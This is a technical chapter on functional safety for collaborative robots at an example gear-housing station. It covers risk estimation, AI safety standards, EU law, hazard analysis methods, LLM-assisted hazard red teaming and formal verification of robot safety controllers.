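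### Estimating risk while the robot works

A distance-based monitor treats a worker who is watching the arm the same as one who has her back to it. Several research groups have tried to calculate a fuller measure of danger from moment to moment. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (Katranis, Plahl and colleagues, 2025) combines three indicators, each between 0 and 1. The researchers chose the formulas by hand, so the method needs no training data and anyone can trace how it reached a score.

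- **Distance:** e^(−α(d − d_min)), where d is the distance between person and robot and α sets how steeply the danger falls. The value is 1 at or inside the minimum distance d_min and 0 beyond the robot's reach.
- **Speed:** ¾ × ((v − v_min)/(v_max − v_min))² + ¼ × (1 + cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between the robot's movement and the direction towards the person.
- **Head:** 1 − e^(−(φ/c)²), where φ is how far the head has turned away from the gripper and c sets how quickly the value rises.

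The total is (distance + speed + 2 × head)/4. The head indicator counts double because it is the only one that describes the person's behaviour. The total is zero whenever the person is out of reach or the robot moves more slowly than v_min, typically 250 mm per second.

Katranis and colleagues compared one recording of a safe handover with one of a dangerous handover. The robot moved the same way in both, and the speed indicator peaked at about 0.55 each time. The distance indicator reached its maximum in both but stayed there much longer in the dangerous handover. The largest difference was in the head direction indicator, which stayed near 0 while the person paid attention and near 1 while the person looked away.

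This shows that the formulas respond to a distracted worker, which is what they were written to do. The researchers report no rates of missed dangers or false alarms, and two recordings could not supply them. They also advise against relying on the total alone, with good reason, as two invented scenes at the station show:

| Scene | Distance | Speed | Head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm heads straight for the assembler at full speed from the minimum distance while she watches | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
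| Arm moves away at just over 250 mm per second, near the edge of its reach, while she faces the other way | about 0 | about 0 | about 1 | about 0.5 |

The scores are nearly equal, although only the first scene needs an immediate stop. The low-speed cut-off is another weakness, because it gives a score of zero to an arm that pushes the housing's sharp edge against a trapped hand at 200 mm per second. The station's contact model allowed only about 50 mm per second. The paper's lower bound for d_min is the robot's speed multiplied by its stopping time, which leaves out the person's movement. For the station's arm at 1 metre per second, this gives 0.3 metres even with the reaction time included, while the full separation formula gives 0.94 metres.

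Developing better methods requires recordings of accidents, which are scarce. *LiHRA* (Plahl, Katranis and colleagues, 2025) compares eight earlier datasets, only two of which contain both intended contact and accidental collisions. One of those two lacks data on the robot's joints, and the other lacks lidar, which measures distances with laser light and produces a cloud of points. The LiHRA dataset combines lidar scans and joint data with the positions of a person's head, shoulders and hands. The researchers measured those positions with virtual-reality trackers because a network trained on labels from existing pose software could not become more accurate than that software.

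The robot hands over boxes, holds boxes for a person to polish, or moves while a person stands nearby. Each activity has a safe version and a version with a staged collision, making six scenarios. The researchers also estimated the force on the gripper from the difference between the measured joint torques and those predicted by a model of the arm. The handover collision produced a clear peak. The other two stood out less, because the arm's yielding controller absorbed part of the impact and the robot stopped itself before the force grew high. Intended touches and picking up a box also produced peaks, so a simple force threshold would not separate normal work from accidents.

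The model also left out the gripper and the box, which shifted the estimates by a few newtons. This error is tolerable for a light box, but a 5 kg housing would add about 49 newtons, more than the 40-newton limit for a sharp edge in the station's contact example.

LiHRA's 4,431 labelled scans, taken at roughly ten a second, cover about seven minutes and include three collisions. A monitor that detected all three could still miss up to 63% of such collisions, at 95% confidence. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second moves 16 cm between scans. The dataset is useful for developing and comparing methods, but far too small to support a safety function. For now, an integrator can reasonably let a risk estimate slow the arm earlier than the conventional monitor requires, but shouldn't let it raise the speed limit.

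### What TR 5469 and TS 22440 ask

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by their influence on the safety function. The examples in the last column apply its levels to the gear-housing station.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make the safety function's decisions | Camera detector triggers the stop |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system without making its decisions | Network checks the scanner's window for dirt |
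| B1 and B2 | Only helps engineers develop the safety function | Coding assistant drafts the monitor's program |
| C | Stands outside the safety function but affects it indirectly | Planner's choices change how often the scanner has to stop the arm |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function | Network on a separate computer checks castings for cracks |

A second scale classifies the technology. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. For Class II, they leave gaps that engineers can close with additional methods. For Class III, no known method reduces the risk sufficiently. Deep networks usually belong in Class II or III. The drafters put the warehouse robot's network in Class II, reasoning that engineers can identify suitable methods for each property it needs. This test is lenient because identifying a method is easier than showing that it works.

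At every level except D, the network may learn only during development. A movement predictor that kept adapting to each assembler during the shift would break this condition even if it never triggered a stop.

The drafters list four checks for the test data. The dataset should include every dangerous situation from the risk analysis, such as a crouching assembler, and cover the reasonable variations of each, such as different aprons and lighting. It should be large and diverse enough, and the network's output should stay stable when an image changes slightly. The drafters also want the training and test data kept independent, if necessary by having a different team do the testing.

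Technical reports contain guidance and no requirements, so a supplier can't claim to comply with TR 5469. ISO and the IEC are turning it into a technical specification, TS 22440, which will have requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, Part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI tools for developing safety functions. Engineers are to use it with the existing functional safety standards. BSI adds that the series applies to all types of AI, gives details on machine learning, and considers how security threats can affect safety. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance on the same subjects. Part 3 will contain examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety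 and AI systems — Part 3*.

### What European law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. As adopted in 2023, it requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour is wholly or partly "self-evolving" and relies on machine learning. For most other machinery, manufacturers can do the assessment themselves. A machine with such self-evolving behaviour must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. It must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data available for a year.

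The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a detector whose training ended before delivery. A supplier might argue that it doesn't, because the detector no longer evolves. But the regulation's stated concerns include dependence on data and opacity, which also apply to a frozen network, so the integrator should ask the assessment body early whether the detector is covered.

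Under the pre-2026 plan, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have applied directly to a learned protective stop, alongside the machinery rules. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs independent assessment. Its requirements for high-risk AI cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

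The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council its decision on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes the postponement and gives 27 July as the date the regulation entered into force.

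For robots, the Machinery Regulation's move from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I matters more than the delay. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that lawmakers moved it because applying both laws together might lead to overlaps. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organization that follows occupational risks in Europe, says that the regulation is now the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, and that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI will become part of it. The integrator of a learned protective stop therefore has to follow the machinery rules and watch for those additions, and should not treat August 2028 as the deadline.

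Before the Omnibus passed, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised that manufacturers have to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonized standards fill in the details. To avoid liability, they also have to consider the state of science and technology, which makes TR 5469 relevant even though nobody can be certified against it.

These rules give the station's integrator a practical reason to let the scanner trigger the stop. The camera system can then slow the arm early without carrying out a safety function, as long as the arm remains safe when the camera misses someone. If the integrator relies on the camera to reduce the required separation distance, the camera is carrying out a safety function and the rules apply to it.

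## Risk analysis on paper

The choice between a scanner and a camera to trigger the protective stop is part of the risk analysis, which the team begins before anyone switches on the arm. ISO 12100, the general international standard on risk assessment for machinery, sets out the procedure.

### The ISO 12100 procedure

The team first sets the machine's limits: who will use it and for what, how much space it needs, and how long its parts last. At the gear-housing station, the use limits include foreseeable misuse, such as reaching for a housing before the arm has stopped. A time limit could be the number of grips after which the gripper's finger pads need replacing. These limits determine what the rest of the analysis covers, so if the team lists the user as "one trained assembler", it will miss the risks to a trainee standing beside her.

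Next, the team looks for hazards in every task in the machine's life, including cleaning and repair. It estimates the risk from each hazard and evaluates whether it is low enough. If it isn't, the team must reduce the risk in a fixed order. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A Risk-Informed Design Framework for Functional Safety System Design of Human–Robot Collaboration*, list the steps as inherently safe design, then safeguards and complementary protective measures, and finally information for use.

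The order makes sense because the later measures depend more on people. A rounded edge protects the assembler at every handover. A scanner protects her as long as it works and nobody bypasses it, and a warning sign helps only if she remembers it at the right moment.

After each measure, the team repeats the analysis, because the measure may have created a new hazard. At the station, this could take several rounds:

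| Round | Hazard | Measure | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Housing traps a hand against the bench | Design: a raised cradle keeps the arm a hand's width above the bench | Assembler lifts the housing from higher up |
| 2 | She drops it while lifting at shoulder height | Design: a lower bench | Arm reaches down below the scanner's plane |
| 3 | Scanner misses a hand beneath the arm | Safeguard: a second scanner lower down | Arm stops whenever she moves the empty tray |
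| 4 | She covers the scanner to avoid the stops | Design: the tray moves outside the scanned area | None found |

ISO 12100 leaves the choice of analysis method to the team. Chemweno, Pintelon and Decre, in *Orienting safety assurance with outcomes of hazard analysis and risk assessment*, reviewed the research on collaborative robots and found that it is often unclear which methods designers can use, or how their safeguards follow from the results. Four common methods give quite different results when applied to the moment the gripper passes the housing to the assembler.

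### Failure mode analysis

In a failure mode analysis, the team lists the components, asks how each could fail, and works out what would happen next.

| Component | Failure | Effect at the handover | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger pad | Wears smooth | Housing slips onto the bench or her hand | Replace after a fixed number of grips |
| Force sensor | Reads too low | Gripper opens as if she had taken the weight | Compare with the known weight before each offer |
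| Camera | Repeats its last image | Arm moves towards a hand that has since moved | Stop if the image's time stamp is old |

Many teams rank the rows by scoring severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplying the scores. This can rank a severe failure below a moderate one. A failure that could crush a hand (10) but is rare (2) and easy to notice (2) gets 40, while a moderate problem with three scores of 4 gets 64. Teams should therefore review every severe failure, however low its product.

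The method suits hardware, because suppliers usually know how their parts fail. It is weak on accidents in which every part works. If the gripper opens a second later than the assembler expects, she may tug at the housing and pull it into herself. The table has no row for this accident because no component has failed.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with one accident, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. Suppose the top event is that the gripper opens before the assembler has a firm hold. Under the sample rules, two tests must both succeed before the gripper opens: the weight has left the gripper, and her hands resist a small movement. The tree then has three branches:

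- The gripper mechanism fails and opens by itself.
- Both tests wrongly succeed at the same handover.
- The force sensor that supplies both tests has a fault that defeats them together.

Each branch is a minimal cut set, which means a smallest combination of failures that is enough to cause the accident. If the failures are rare and independent, the probability of the top event is roughly

p ≈ p(mechanism) + p(weight test) × p(resistance test) + p(shared sensor)

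If the mechanism fails once in a million handovers, each test wrongly succeeds once in a thousand, and the sensor fault occurs once in 100,000, the gripper would open too early 12 times in a million handovers. At 240 handovers a shift, that is about once in 350 shifts.

Making one of the tests ten times more reliable would lengthen that interval to only about 375 shifts, because most of the risk comes from the shared sensor. Giving each test its own sensor would lengthen it to about 2,100 shifts. The engineers may never know the true probabilities, but they can still use the tree to see where a second sensor is worth buying.

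Wu and colleagues used a fault tree for a semi-automated vineyard tractor, driven either by a person or by software with cameras and lidar. They first divided the machine into hazard zones, listed the tasks in each zone and the functions each task needs, and applied the guide words "no", "part of" and "other than" to every function. For a pruning attachment, "other than" led them to consider that the software might mistake a bystander for leaves. Their safeguards included keeping bystanders away and adding a second detection algorithm.

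They then drew a tree for the navigation system failing while a farmer works nearby. It has 18 minimal cut sets. Three are single events, and the other 15 each pair one of three events with one of five, as one would expect from two detection channels that back each other up. From the severity of the harm, the farmer's exposure and the chance of controlling the situation, they derived a required performance level of c.

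Wu and colleagues recommend reducing the number of cut sets or eliminating the events in them. The three single events deserve attention first because each can disable navigation alone. The study is a worked example and isn't meant to find every hazard. Wu and colleagues claim their method is more systematic than traditional ones, but they didn't test them side by side. They also left failures of individual components out of the hazard search because inspection and maintenance can prevent them, but a component such as a camera can still fail between inspections.

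Fault trees have two weaknesses at the gear-housing station. Each tree covers only the accident someone chose to put at the top. If a learned detector's failure is one of the causes, calculating the probability of the accident also requires the detector's failure rate, which is hard to establish.

### HAZOP-UML

Engineers developed HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, in the 1960s. A team applies guide words such as "more", "less" or "reverse" to each intended step of a process. HAZOP-UML, Jérémie Guiochet's version, applies guide words to diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language, a standard notation for software design. One such diagram shows the sequence of messages between participants. In the handover, a message can be a light, a touch or the opening of the gripper.

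| Message | Guide word | Deviation | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light marks an offer | Other than | Gripper is holding a cover | She braces for the wrong weight |
| Hand touches the housing | Early | She reaches before the arm has stopped | Moving edge strikes her fingers |
| Gripper releases | Late | It opens while she is tugging | Housing jerks towards her |
| Gripper releases | Part of | One finger opens and the other sticks | Housing swings down on one side |

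The third row describes the accident that the failure mode analysis could not include. The team finds it almost automatically, because someone has to apply "late" to the release even if the gripper works perfectly. The drawback is a long table. Twelve messages and seven guide words give 84 combinations, many of them meaningless, and tired analysts may start skipping rows.

### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. The team draws a diagram of who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. At the station, the planner instructs the controller, the controller drives the arm, and the assembler and her supervisor can stop or restart it. For each order, the team lists the unsafe control actions, which are the cases where it would be unsafe to give the order, leave it out, give it too early or late, or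 end it too soon or keep it up too long. The team then asks why a competent person or working software might still act that way.

| Control action | Unsafe when | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planner orders the next housing | Her hands are inside the last one | Its information dates from before she reached in |
| Controller holds the arm still | It stops doing so while her fingers are round the housing | It treats an open gripper as the end of the handover |
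| Assembler presses stop | She doesn't press it when the gripper catches her sleeve | Both her hands are holding the housing |
| Supervisor restarts the arm | Someone is crouching behind the bench | The rack blocks the view from the button |

Each reason suggests a requirement. The planner's order should expire unless a fresh reading shows that the assembler's hands are clear, and she needs a way to stop the arm without using her hands, such as a foot switch. STPA gives no probabilities, so the team still has to decide which of these problems to fix first.

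### Choosing a method

The table shows where each method would probably identify five hazards at the station. The fault tree is for a gripper that opens too early.

| Hazard | Failure mode analysis | Fault tree | HAZOP-UML | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force sensor reads too low | Yes | Yes | As a cause of early release | As a cause of early release |
| One sensor fault defeats both release tests | Only if someone traces the sensor to both | Yes | Unlikely | Possibly |
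| Gripper releases late and she tugs | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Planner presents a housing over busy hands | No | No | Yes | Yes, with a reason |
| Trainee reaches in from the next bench | No | No | Only if the diagram includes him | Only if the diagram includes him |

An integrator who has a few days for the analysis should begin with STPA or HAZOP-UML, because most hazards specific to shared work come from timing and misunderstanding. A fault tree is worth the effort for the few functions that must not fail, such as the release and the protective stop. The gripper and sensor suppliers can often provide much of the failure mode analysis.

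### Guide words and STPA on a mammography robot

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies two of these approaches together to MammoBot, a prototype with two arms that hold a patient in position for a breast X-ray. Staff can't support the patient themselves because of the radiation. Radiographers, engineers and people with experience of limited mobility helped design the process, which the team drew as a diagram with 18 actions and decisions.

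The first analysis used SHARD, a relative of HAZOP for computer systems. Its five guide words are omission, commission (doing something without a valid trigger), early, late and value. The analysis produced 77 rows, 33 of which the team rated as high hazards. The second used STPA and covered only actions by the radiographer and the patient. It produced 35 unsafe control actions, such as approving a movement without checking its safety margins, and seven common errors that could occur at any stage.

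As a result, the team tightened all 19 of the robot's original requirements and added eight. Three came from SHARD, three from STPA and two from both. Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that either method alone would probably have missed some hazards. Their study can't confirm this, because they left technical faults out of the STPA to avoid repeating the first analysis, and a full STPA might have found many of the same problems.

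The team rated acting too early as much more dangerous than acting too late. Seven of the 12 rows for "early" have the high rating, compared with two of the 14 for "late". Those two concern slow detection of a fault and slow response to a request to stop. The team's remedies therefore make the robot wait, for instance by requiring a period of stability after the patient changes posture and a fresh check after every interruption.

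These ratings don't carry over to other robots. For MammoBot, releasing the patient late counts as an annoyance, because she stays supported for longer than necessary. At the gear-housing station, the assembler learns to tug when the robot releases late. An integrator can borrow the guide words and even the list of deviations from a published analysis, but has to work out the consequences again for the new robot.

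The requirements are also untested. Stefanakos and colleagues worked from a model of the process, without observing the robot in clinical use, and describe the results as input for later verification. The number of rows measures how thorough the team was, but it is only weak evidence of how many injuries the changes would prevent.

### Questions for the AI components

A guide word such as "other than" can remind the team that a plan might be wrong, but it doesn't help them work out what kinds of wrong plan to expect. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, offer more specific questions. In their five-step method, the team draws the activities of the person and the machine, marks each point where information passes between them, applies a general list of failures to those points, adapts the list to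 the application, and traces each failure's causes and effects through the diagram.

The list asks about six properties of an AI system's output. Applied to the station's planner, the questions could read:

| Property | Question about the planner |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the next step acceptable? |
| Bias | Do its errors follow a pattern, such as always leaving out the same check? |
| Variability | Does the same work order always produce the same steps? |
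| Stability | Does a small change in the wording change the steps? |
| Uncertainty | Does the output indicate when the plan is a guess? |
| Robustness | What happens with a part just outside the intended range? |

A second set of questions covers how the person responds to the output. She may use it as the designer intended, rely on it where she shouldn't, abuse it, or ignore it. Tracing connects the two sets of questions. For example, if the planner's display of the next part changes three times in a minute, the assembler may stop reading it and then miss a change that matters.

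Larwood and colleagues at the engineering firm Synoptix illustrate the method with an invented air traffic control system that recommends a landing order. If the controller can't understand a recommendation in time, she may ignore the system or follow it blindly. The example involves no robot, and they don't count the hazards found or compare the method with another. The questions are still worth adding to a HAZOP-UML or STPA table, because they take little effort and cover behaviour that a list of hardware failures leaves out.

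### AI assistance in the search

A language model can also help the analysts. Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, tested a procedure from NASA's Johnson Space Center and the University of Michigan. Red teaming means attacking one's own plans to find their weaknesses. The target here is a task model, a list of the possible states of the world and the actions the robot can take.

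Each round has three levels. In the first, software lists candidate transitions (s, a, s′), meaning that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the team looks for any that are impossible or dangerous. Ten yes-or-no facts about the gear-housing station would give 1,024 states, and six actions would make 6,144 state-action combinations, so the listing is best done by computer. In the second level, the software lists the assumptions behind each action about what is true before and after it. "Open the gripper", for example, relies on someone holding the housing. In the third, a simple chatbot asks broader questions, such as whether independent sources describe failures in this field.

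ChatGPT answered the challenges and proposed all the new states and actions. It made many suggestions but often struggled to turn them into usable changes, so one of the researchers narrowed them to between two and five at each level.

The team built models for eight settings, from a lunar habitat to household repairs. It then took known failures from outside documents and gave a conventional planning program 50 tasks per setting, each starting with some of those failures. The program found a plan in 350 of 400 tasks, ranging from all 50 for both assembly and repairs to 32 for a fictional nuclear attack. In 12 trials with real robots, a second model trained on the results chose suitable protective actions in all seven lunar trials and three of five household trials. In the other two, changes in lighting affected how the robot recognised colours, so it never detected the hazard.

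These results show that the procedure can produce models good enough to plan around known failures, but not how many hazards it finds. Sheetz and colleagues didn't compare it with a HAZOP or an STPA, or with the same researcher working without ChatGPT, so it's unclear how much ChatGPT contributed. Language models have improved since, so a repeat might go better.

In one setting, the team continued for ten rounds, and the suggestions began to repeat around the sixth. Stopping there is reasonable, but repetition can mean that the participants have run out of ideas while hazards remain. Sheetz and colleagues say that the rounds don't solve the problem of "unknown unknowns". At the gear-housing station, if one language model searches for another's mistakes, both may overlook the same ones, much as two detectors trained on similar pictures do. The assistant is best used to add hazards to the list,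 while people decide which to remove.

### Agreement between analysts

If two competent teams analysed the same station and found different hazards, the result would depend partly on which team the integrator had hired. Disagreement can also change the required equipment. On the risk graph that the IFA describes, the safety function protecting an assembler who is often exposed but can usually pull away must meet performance level (PL) b if her injury would heal and PL d if it wouldn't. The highest permitted rate of dangerous failures for PL d is a tenth of that for PL b.

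Published rankings can hide such differences. Matsulevitš, Majak and colleagues (2025), in *Human-robot interaction*, asked seven experts from industry and universities to compare five groups of risk, and then scored 19 individual risks. Violation of the minimum distance came first, just ahead of an emergency stop that doesn't work. Overreliance on robots came twelfth. The paper gives one expert's comparisons and the pooled result, but not how much the seven experts disagreed, so readers can't tell whether the order reflects a consensus or an average of conflicting views.

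The ranking also follows from how the risks were grouped. The experts gave physical issues the greatest weight, and the five risks in that group took the first five places. The mammography study, by contrast, lists overtrust among the errors that can occur at any stage. A team that used the ranking to decide what to analyse might spend too little time on trust, even though trust affects whether the assembler is still watching when a safeguard fails.

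An integrator can measure agreement on its own project by having two teams list hazards separately. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams missed, by a method biologists use to count fish. If one team finds n₁ hazards, the other finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the total is about n₁n₂/m. For example, if the teams find 40 and 30 hazards, with 20 in common, the estimated total is 60. They have found 50 different hazards, so about ten are still missing. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the obvious ones, so the true number missing is probably higher.

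### Can analysts find what they can't imagine?

Critics object that a team can write down only the hazards that occur to it. Stefanakos and colleagues concede part of this point, noting that SHARD depends on analysts who think creatively. Guide words help a team think of more hazards. For example, "part of" prompts analysts to consider a gripper that opens only one finger, which few people would think of otherwise. However, guide words apply only to what the diagram contains, so if it leaves out the trainee at the next bench, they won't prompt the team to consider him.

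The objection is therefore strongest against the first step of ISO 12100, where the team decides who and what to include in the analysis. The best remedy is to involve people who know the work. The mammography team consulted the Spinal Injuries Association about the difficulties patients might have getting into position. It also allowed for patients meeting the robot only once every three years, and so never getting used to it. At the station, a night-shift assembler may know that people rest spare bearings on the scanner housing, which drawings of the bench won't show.

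An integrator can judge how much a paper analysis misses only by comparing it with an outside source. Of the four case studies, only the red-teaming experiment did this. It used failures from outside documents, and its models failed to handle them in one of eight tasks. Software can also search a simulated station for combinations of events that nobody listed, and near misses at similar stations can supply others. The integrator should keep the analysis open to such additions and record the source of each hazard, because a list that came entirely from the same two engineers is probably too short.

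## Formal verification of safety rules

A hazard analysis produces safety rules, such as "the gripper never opens before the assembler has a firm hold". The team can test a rule by running the station, but this checks only the runs they try. If the assembler and the robot each carry out ten actions in a fixed order, the two sequences can interleave in 184,756 ways. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of the station obeys the rule in every possible interleaving.

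### Model checking

In model checking, engineers describe the station as a set of states and the steps that lead from one to another. They write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time:

always (gripper opens → assembler has a firm hold)

A program then searches the model for a sequence of steps that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it outputs the sequence as a counterexample. If a complete search finds none, the rule holds for the model.

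At the gear-housing station, the assembler might take a firm enough hold to pass the gripper's test, then let go to catch a rolling bearing just before the gripper opens. Testers could run the station for months without seeing this sequence. The program will find it quickly, but only if the model allows her to let go at that moment.

In *SAFER-HRC*, Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues applied model checking to a cell where a KUKA arm drives screws into a workpiece that an operator holds. They divided the cell into nine areas and specified what must be true before, during and after each action. The search for counterexamples took a few seconds. In one counterexample, the operator leans in to watch the screwdriving, and the arm hits her face as it withdraws. In another, she lets go of the workpiece too early. The researchers changed the model so that the robot pauses if any body part except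 a hand is near the work, and drives screws only while the operator is holding the workpiece.

*Formal Model of Human Erroneous Behavior for Safety Analysis in Collaborative Robotics* (Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version in which the modelled operator can make mistakes. She can repeat, skip or delay an action, start or stop it too early, or insert an action from another task. She can also stand in the wrong place or do the work badly. The model leaves out the causes of these mistakes, since a tired operator and an untrained one can end up in the same danger.

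Each combination of robot part, body part and location has a risk score from 0 to 2. The rule requires that whenever a score reaches 2, a protective measure bring it below 2 within a set time. In one sequence, at time step 3, the operator tells the robot to resume before she has done her inspection, and by step 8 the robot's arm endangers her head and arms. Limits on the robot arm's force and speed keep the risk low.

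Askarpour and colleagues checked two work cells with KUKA arms, and each search took 320 to 480 seconds on a desktop computer. They also demonstrated the first cell on a shop floor, but the paper's evidence comes from the model.

In *Safety Assessment of Collaborative Robotics through Automated Formal Verification* (2018), Vicentini, Askarpour and colleagues applied formal verification to a mobile arm that served several stations and worked with two people. The program found 27 hazards in 60 situations, and 45% came from misuse or mistakes. Building the model took an estimated several days, and each round then took just under 20 minutes on average. From their own experience, the researchers consider this less work than a thorough manual assessment.

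They simplified the model to keep the search manageable. Speeds and forces have levels such as "low" and "mid", so a proof that the force stays low doesn't establish that the housing presses on a hand with less than 40 newtons. The model also assumes that every protective measure works, which leaves out the scanner's failure rate. The 2019 version searches 40 or 60 time units ahead and allows at most four human errors in a task of about twenty actions, so the proof doesn't cover a trainee who makes a fifth.

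In *Formal Verification-based Risk Assessment for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019), Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues say that to be validated, the method must find at least every hazard that human experts find, with comparable risk scores. This is a sensible minimum, but a tool could meet it and still miss a hazard that the experts also missed. Safety engineers also have to understand the output, and they are usually not fond of formal methods, so Askarpour, Rossi and Tiryakiler linked the model checker to a 3D simulator in *Co-Simulation of Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020).

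### Generating a safety controller

In controller synthesis, software searches for a controller that meets given requirements. Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues (2021) used this method in the CSI:Cobot project, as described in *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration*. In their work cell, at a UK company, an operator and a robot arm exchange parts across a bench, and the robot takes the parts to a spot welder. A laser range finder detects people near the welder, and a light barrier detects an arm reaching across the bench.

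They modelled the cell as a Markov decision process, in which the controller chooses some steps and others happen with a given probability. At the gear-housing station, for example, suppose a sensor detects 99.9% of the assembler's reaches towards the moving arm, and an undetected reach has a 10% chance of ending in contact. After a detected reach, the controller can slow the arm, which leaves a 1% chance of contact, or stop it, which leaves none.

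| Response to a detected reach | Chance of contact per reach | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 1.01% | 2 s |
| Stop | 0.01% | 10 s |

If the chance of contact must be at most 0.1%, the software has to choose the stop despite the delay. But if the sensor detects only 98% of reaches, the chance of contact is 0.2% even with the stop, and neither controller meets the requirement. The calculation is exact, but its result is accurate only if the detection rate entered is accurate.

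Gleirscher and colleagues applied the same principle to a larger model. They chose controllers by risk and productivity and checked that these bring the cell into a safe state after a hazard is detected. If the operator is close to the active welding point, the controller switches off the welder, stops the arm and requires a reset. If she has only entered the safeguarded area, it switches off the welder, limits the arm according to her distance and tells her to leave. Work resumes once she has left.

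The model records the operator's position separately from what the sensors detect. If an engineer sets the two equal, the model can't represent a person crouching below the scanner, and the automatic restart looks harmless. The model also assumes that the controller responds after every completed action, but a real operator may take another step before it reacts.

The University of Sheffield had a physical replica of the cell, but because of Covid restrictions the researchers tested the generated software on a digital twin, a simulation built to mirror the real cell. They ran randomized scenarios and checked the recorded behaviour against the properties they had verified in the model. Such checks help expose errors introduced when software translates the model into code. *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (2021) goes further, with a test suite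 that can establish that the code is correct under certain assumptions about its implementation. The researchers altered the code to check that the tests would catch faults.

### Reachability analysis during operation

A learned control policy has no list of steps to put into a model. Reachability analysis gets round this by checking each proposed movement just before the arm makes it. Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich, Jakob Thumm and others have developed a program called SARA shield for this purpose. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) applied the approach to controllers that learn by trial and error. The shield is a safety filter that works in four steps:

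1. It turns the policy's proposed action into a movement.
2. It plans one short step of that movement, followed by braking to a complete stop.
3. It calculates all the space the robot could occupy until it stops, and all the space each part of the person's body could reach in that time.
4. If the two don't overlap, the arm takes the step. Otherwise it follows the last plan that passed, which ends in a stop.

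The arm starts at rest, and every approved step comes with an approved way to stop. By induction, the arm always has a safe plan, whatever the policy outputs, as long as the assumptions hold.

Suppose the arm is carrying a housing straight towards the assembler, and its leading edge is 0.70 metres from the last measured position of her hand. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) uses a maximum hand speed of 2.0 metres per second, from the standard ISO 13855, and a control cycle of 4 milliseconds. The other values are assumed for the station: a hand measurement that is 0.1 seconds old, braking at 5 m/s², 5 cm of measurement error and 10 cm for the size of the hand.

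| | Arm at 1.0 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the measurement | 0.100 s | 0.100 s |
| Next step | 0.004 s | 0.004 s |
| Braking | 0.200 s | 0.050 s |
| Total time | 0.304 s | 0.154 s |
| Distance the hand could travel | 0.61 m | 0.31 m |
| Measurement error and hand size | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Radius the hand could reach | 0.76 m | 0.46 m |
| Distance to the housing once it has stopped | 0.60 m | 0.69 m |
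| Verdict | Refuse the step | Allow the step |

The shield's check uses quantities similar to those in the separation formula, but it also uses the arm's planned path. The shield could therefore allow the arm to move away from the hand at a speed that would be blocked if the arm were approaching.

Frequent refusals slow a robot down. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes ways to replace or adjust unsafe actions early, so that the arm needs its emergency plan less often. The researchers tried them on a six-jointed arm near a person. The shield can also allow contact. In *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for training robots, one mode slows the robot to 5 mm per second before any touch, a tenth of the speed the station's contact model allowed for a sharp edge against a trapped hand. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous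 Manipulation in Human Environments* instead limits the robot's kinetic energy at contact, which permits faster movement where a touch would do little harm.

### A learned prediction inside the proof

Assuming that a hand can move at 2 metres per second in any direction makes the reachable space large. Thumm and colleagues replace this assumption with a neural network's predictions from camera images. They compare the predictions with recorded movements not used in training, and enlarge the region around each predicted joint until it would have contained the true position 99.99% of the time. This technique, called conformal prediction, reduced the median volume from 0.686 to 0.090 cubic metres.

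It also makes the proof statistical. In the test data, joints lay outside their predicted regions 0.016% of the time, compared with the intended 0.01%. To estimate how often such errors would be dangerous, the researchers replayed the failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated robot. Four of these replays ended in a contact that the shield did not prevent. From this, the researchers calculated with 99.999% confidence that there would be at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, just inside the range for PL d.

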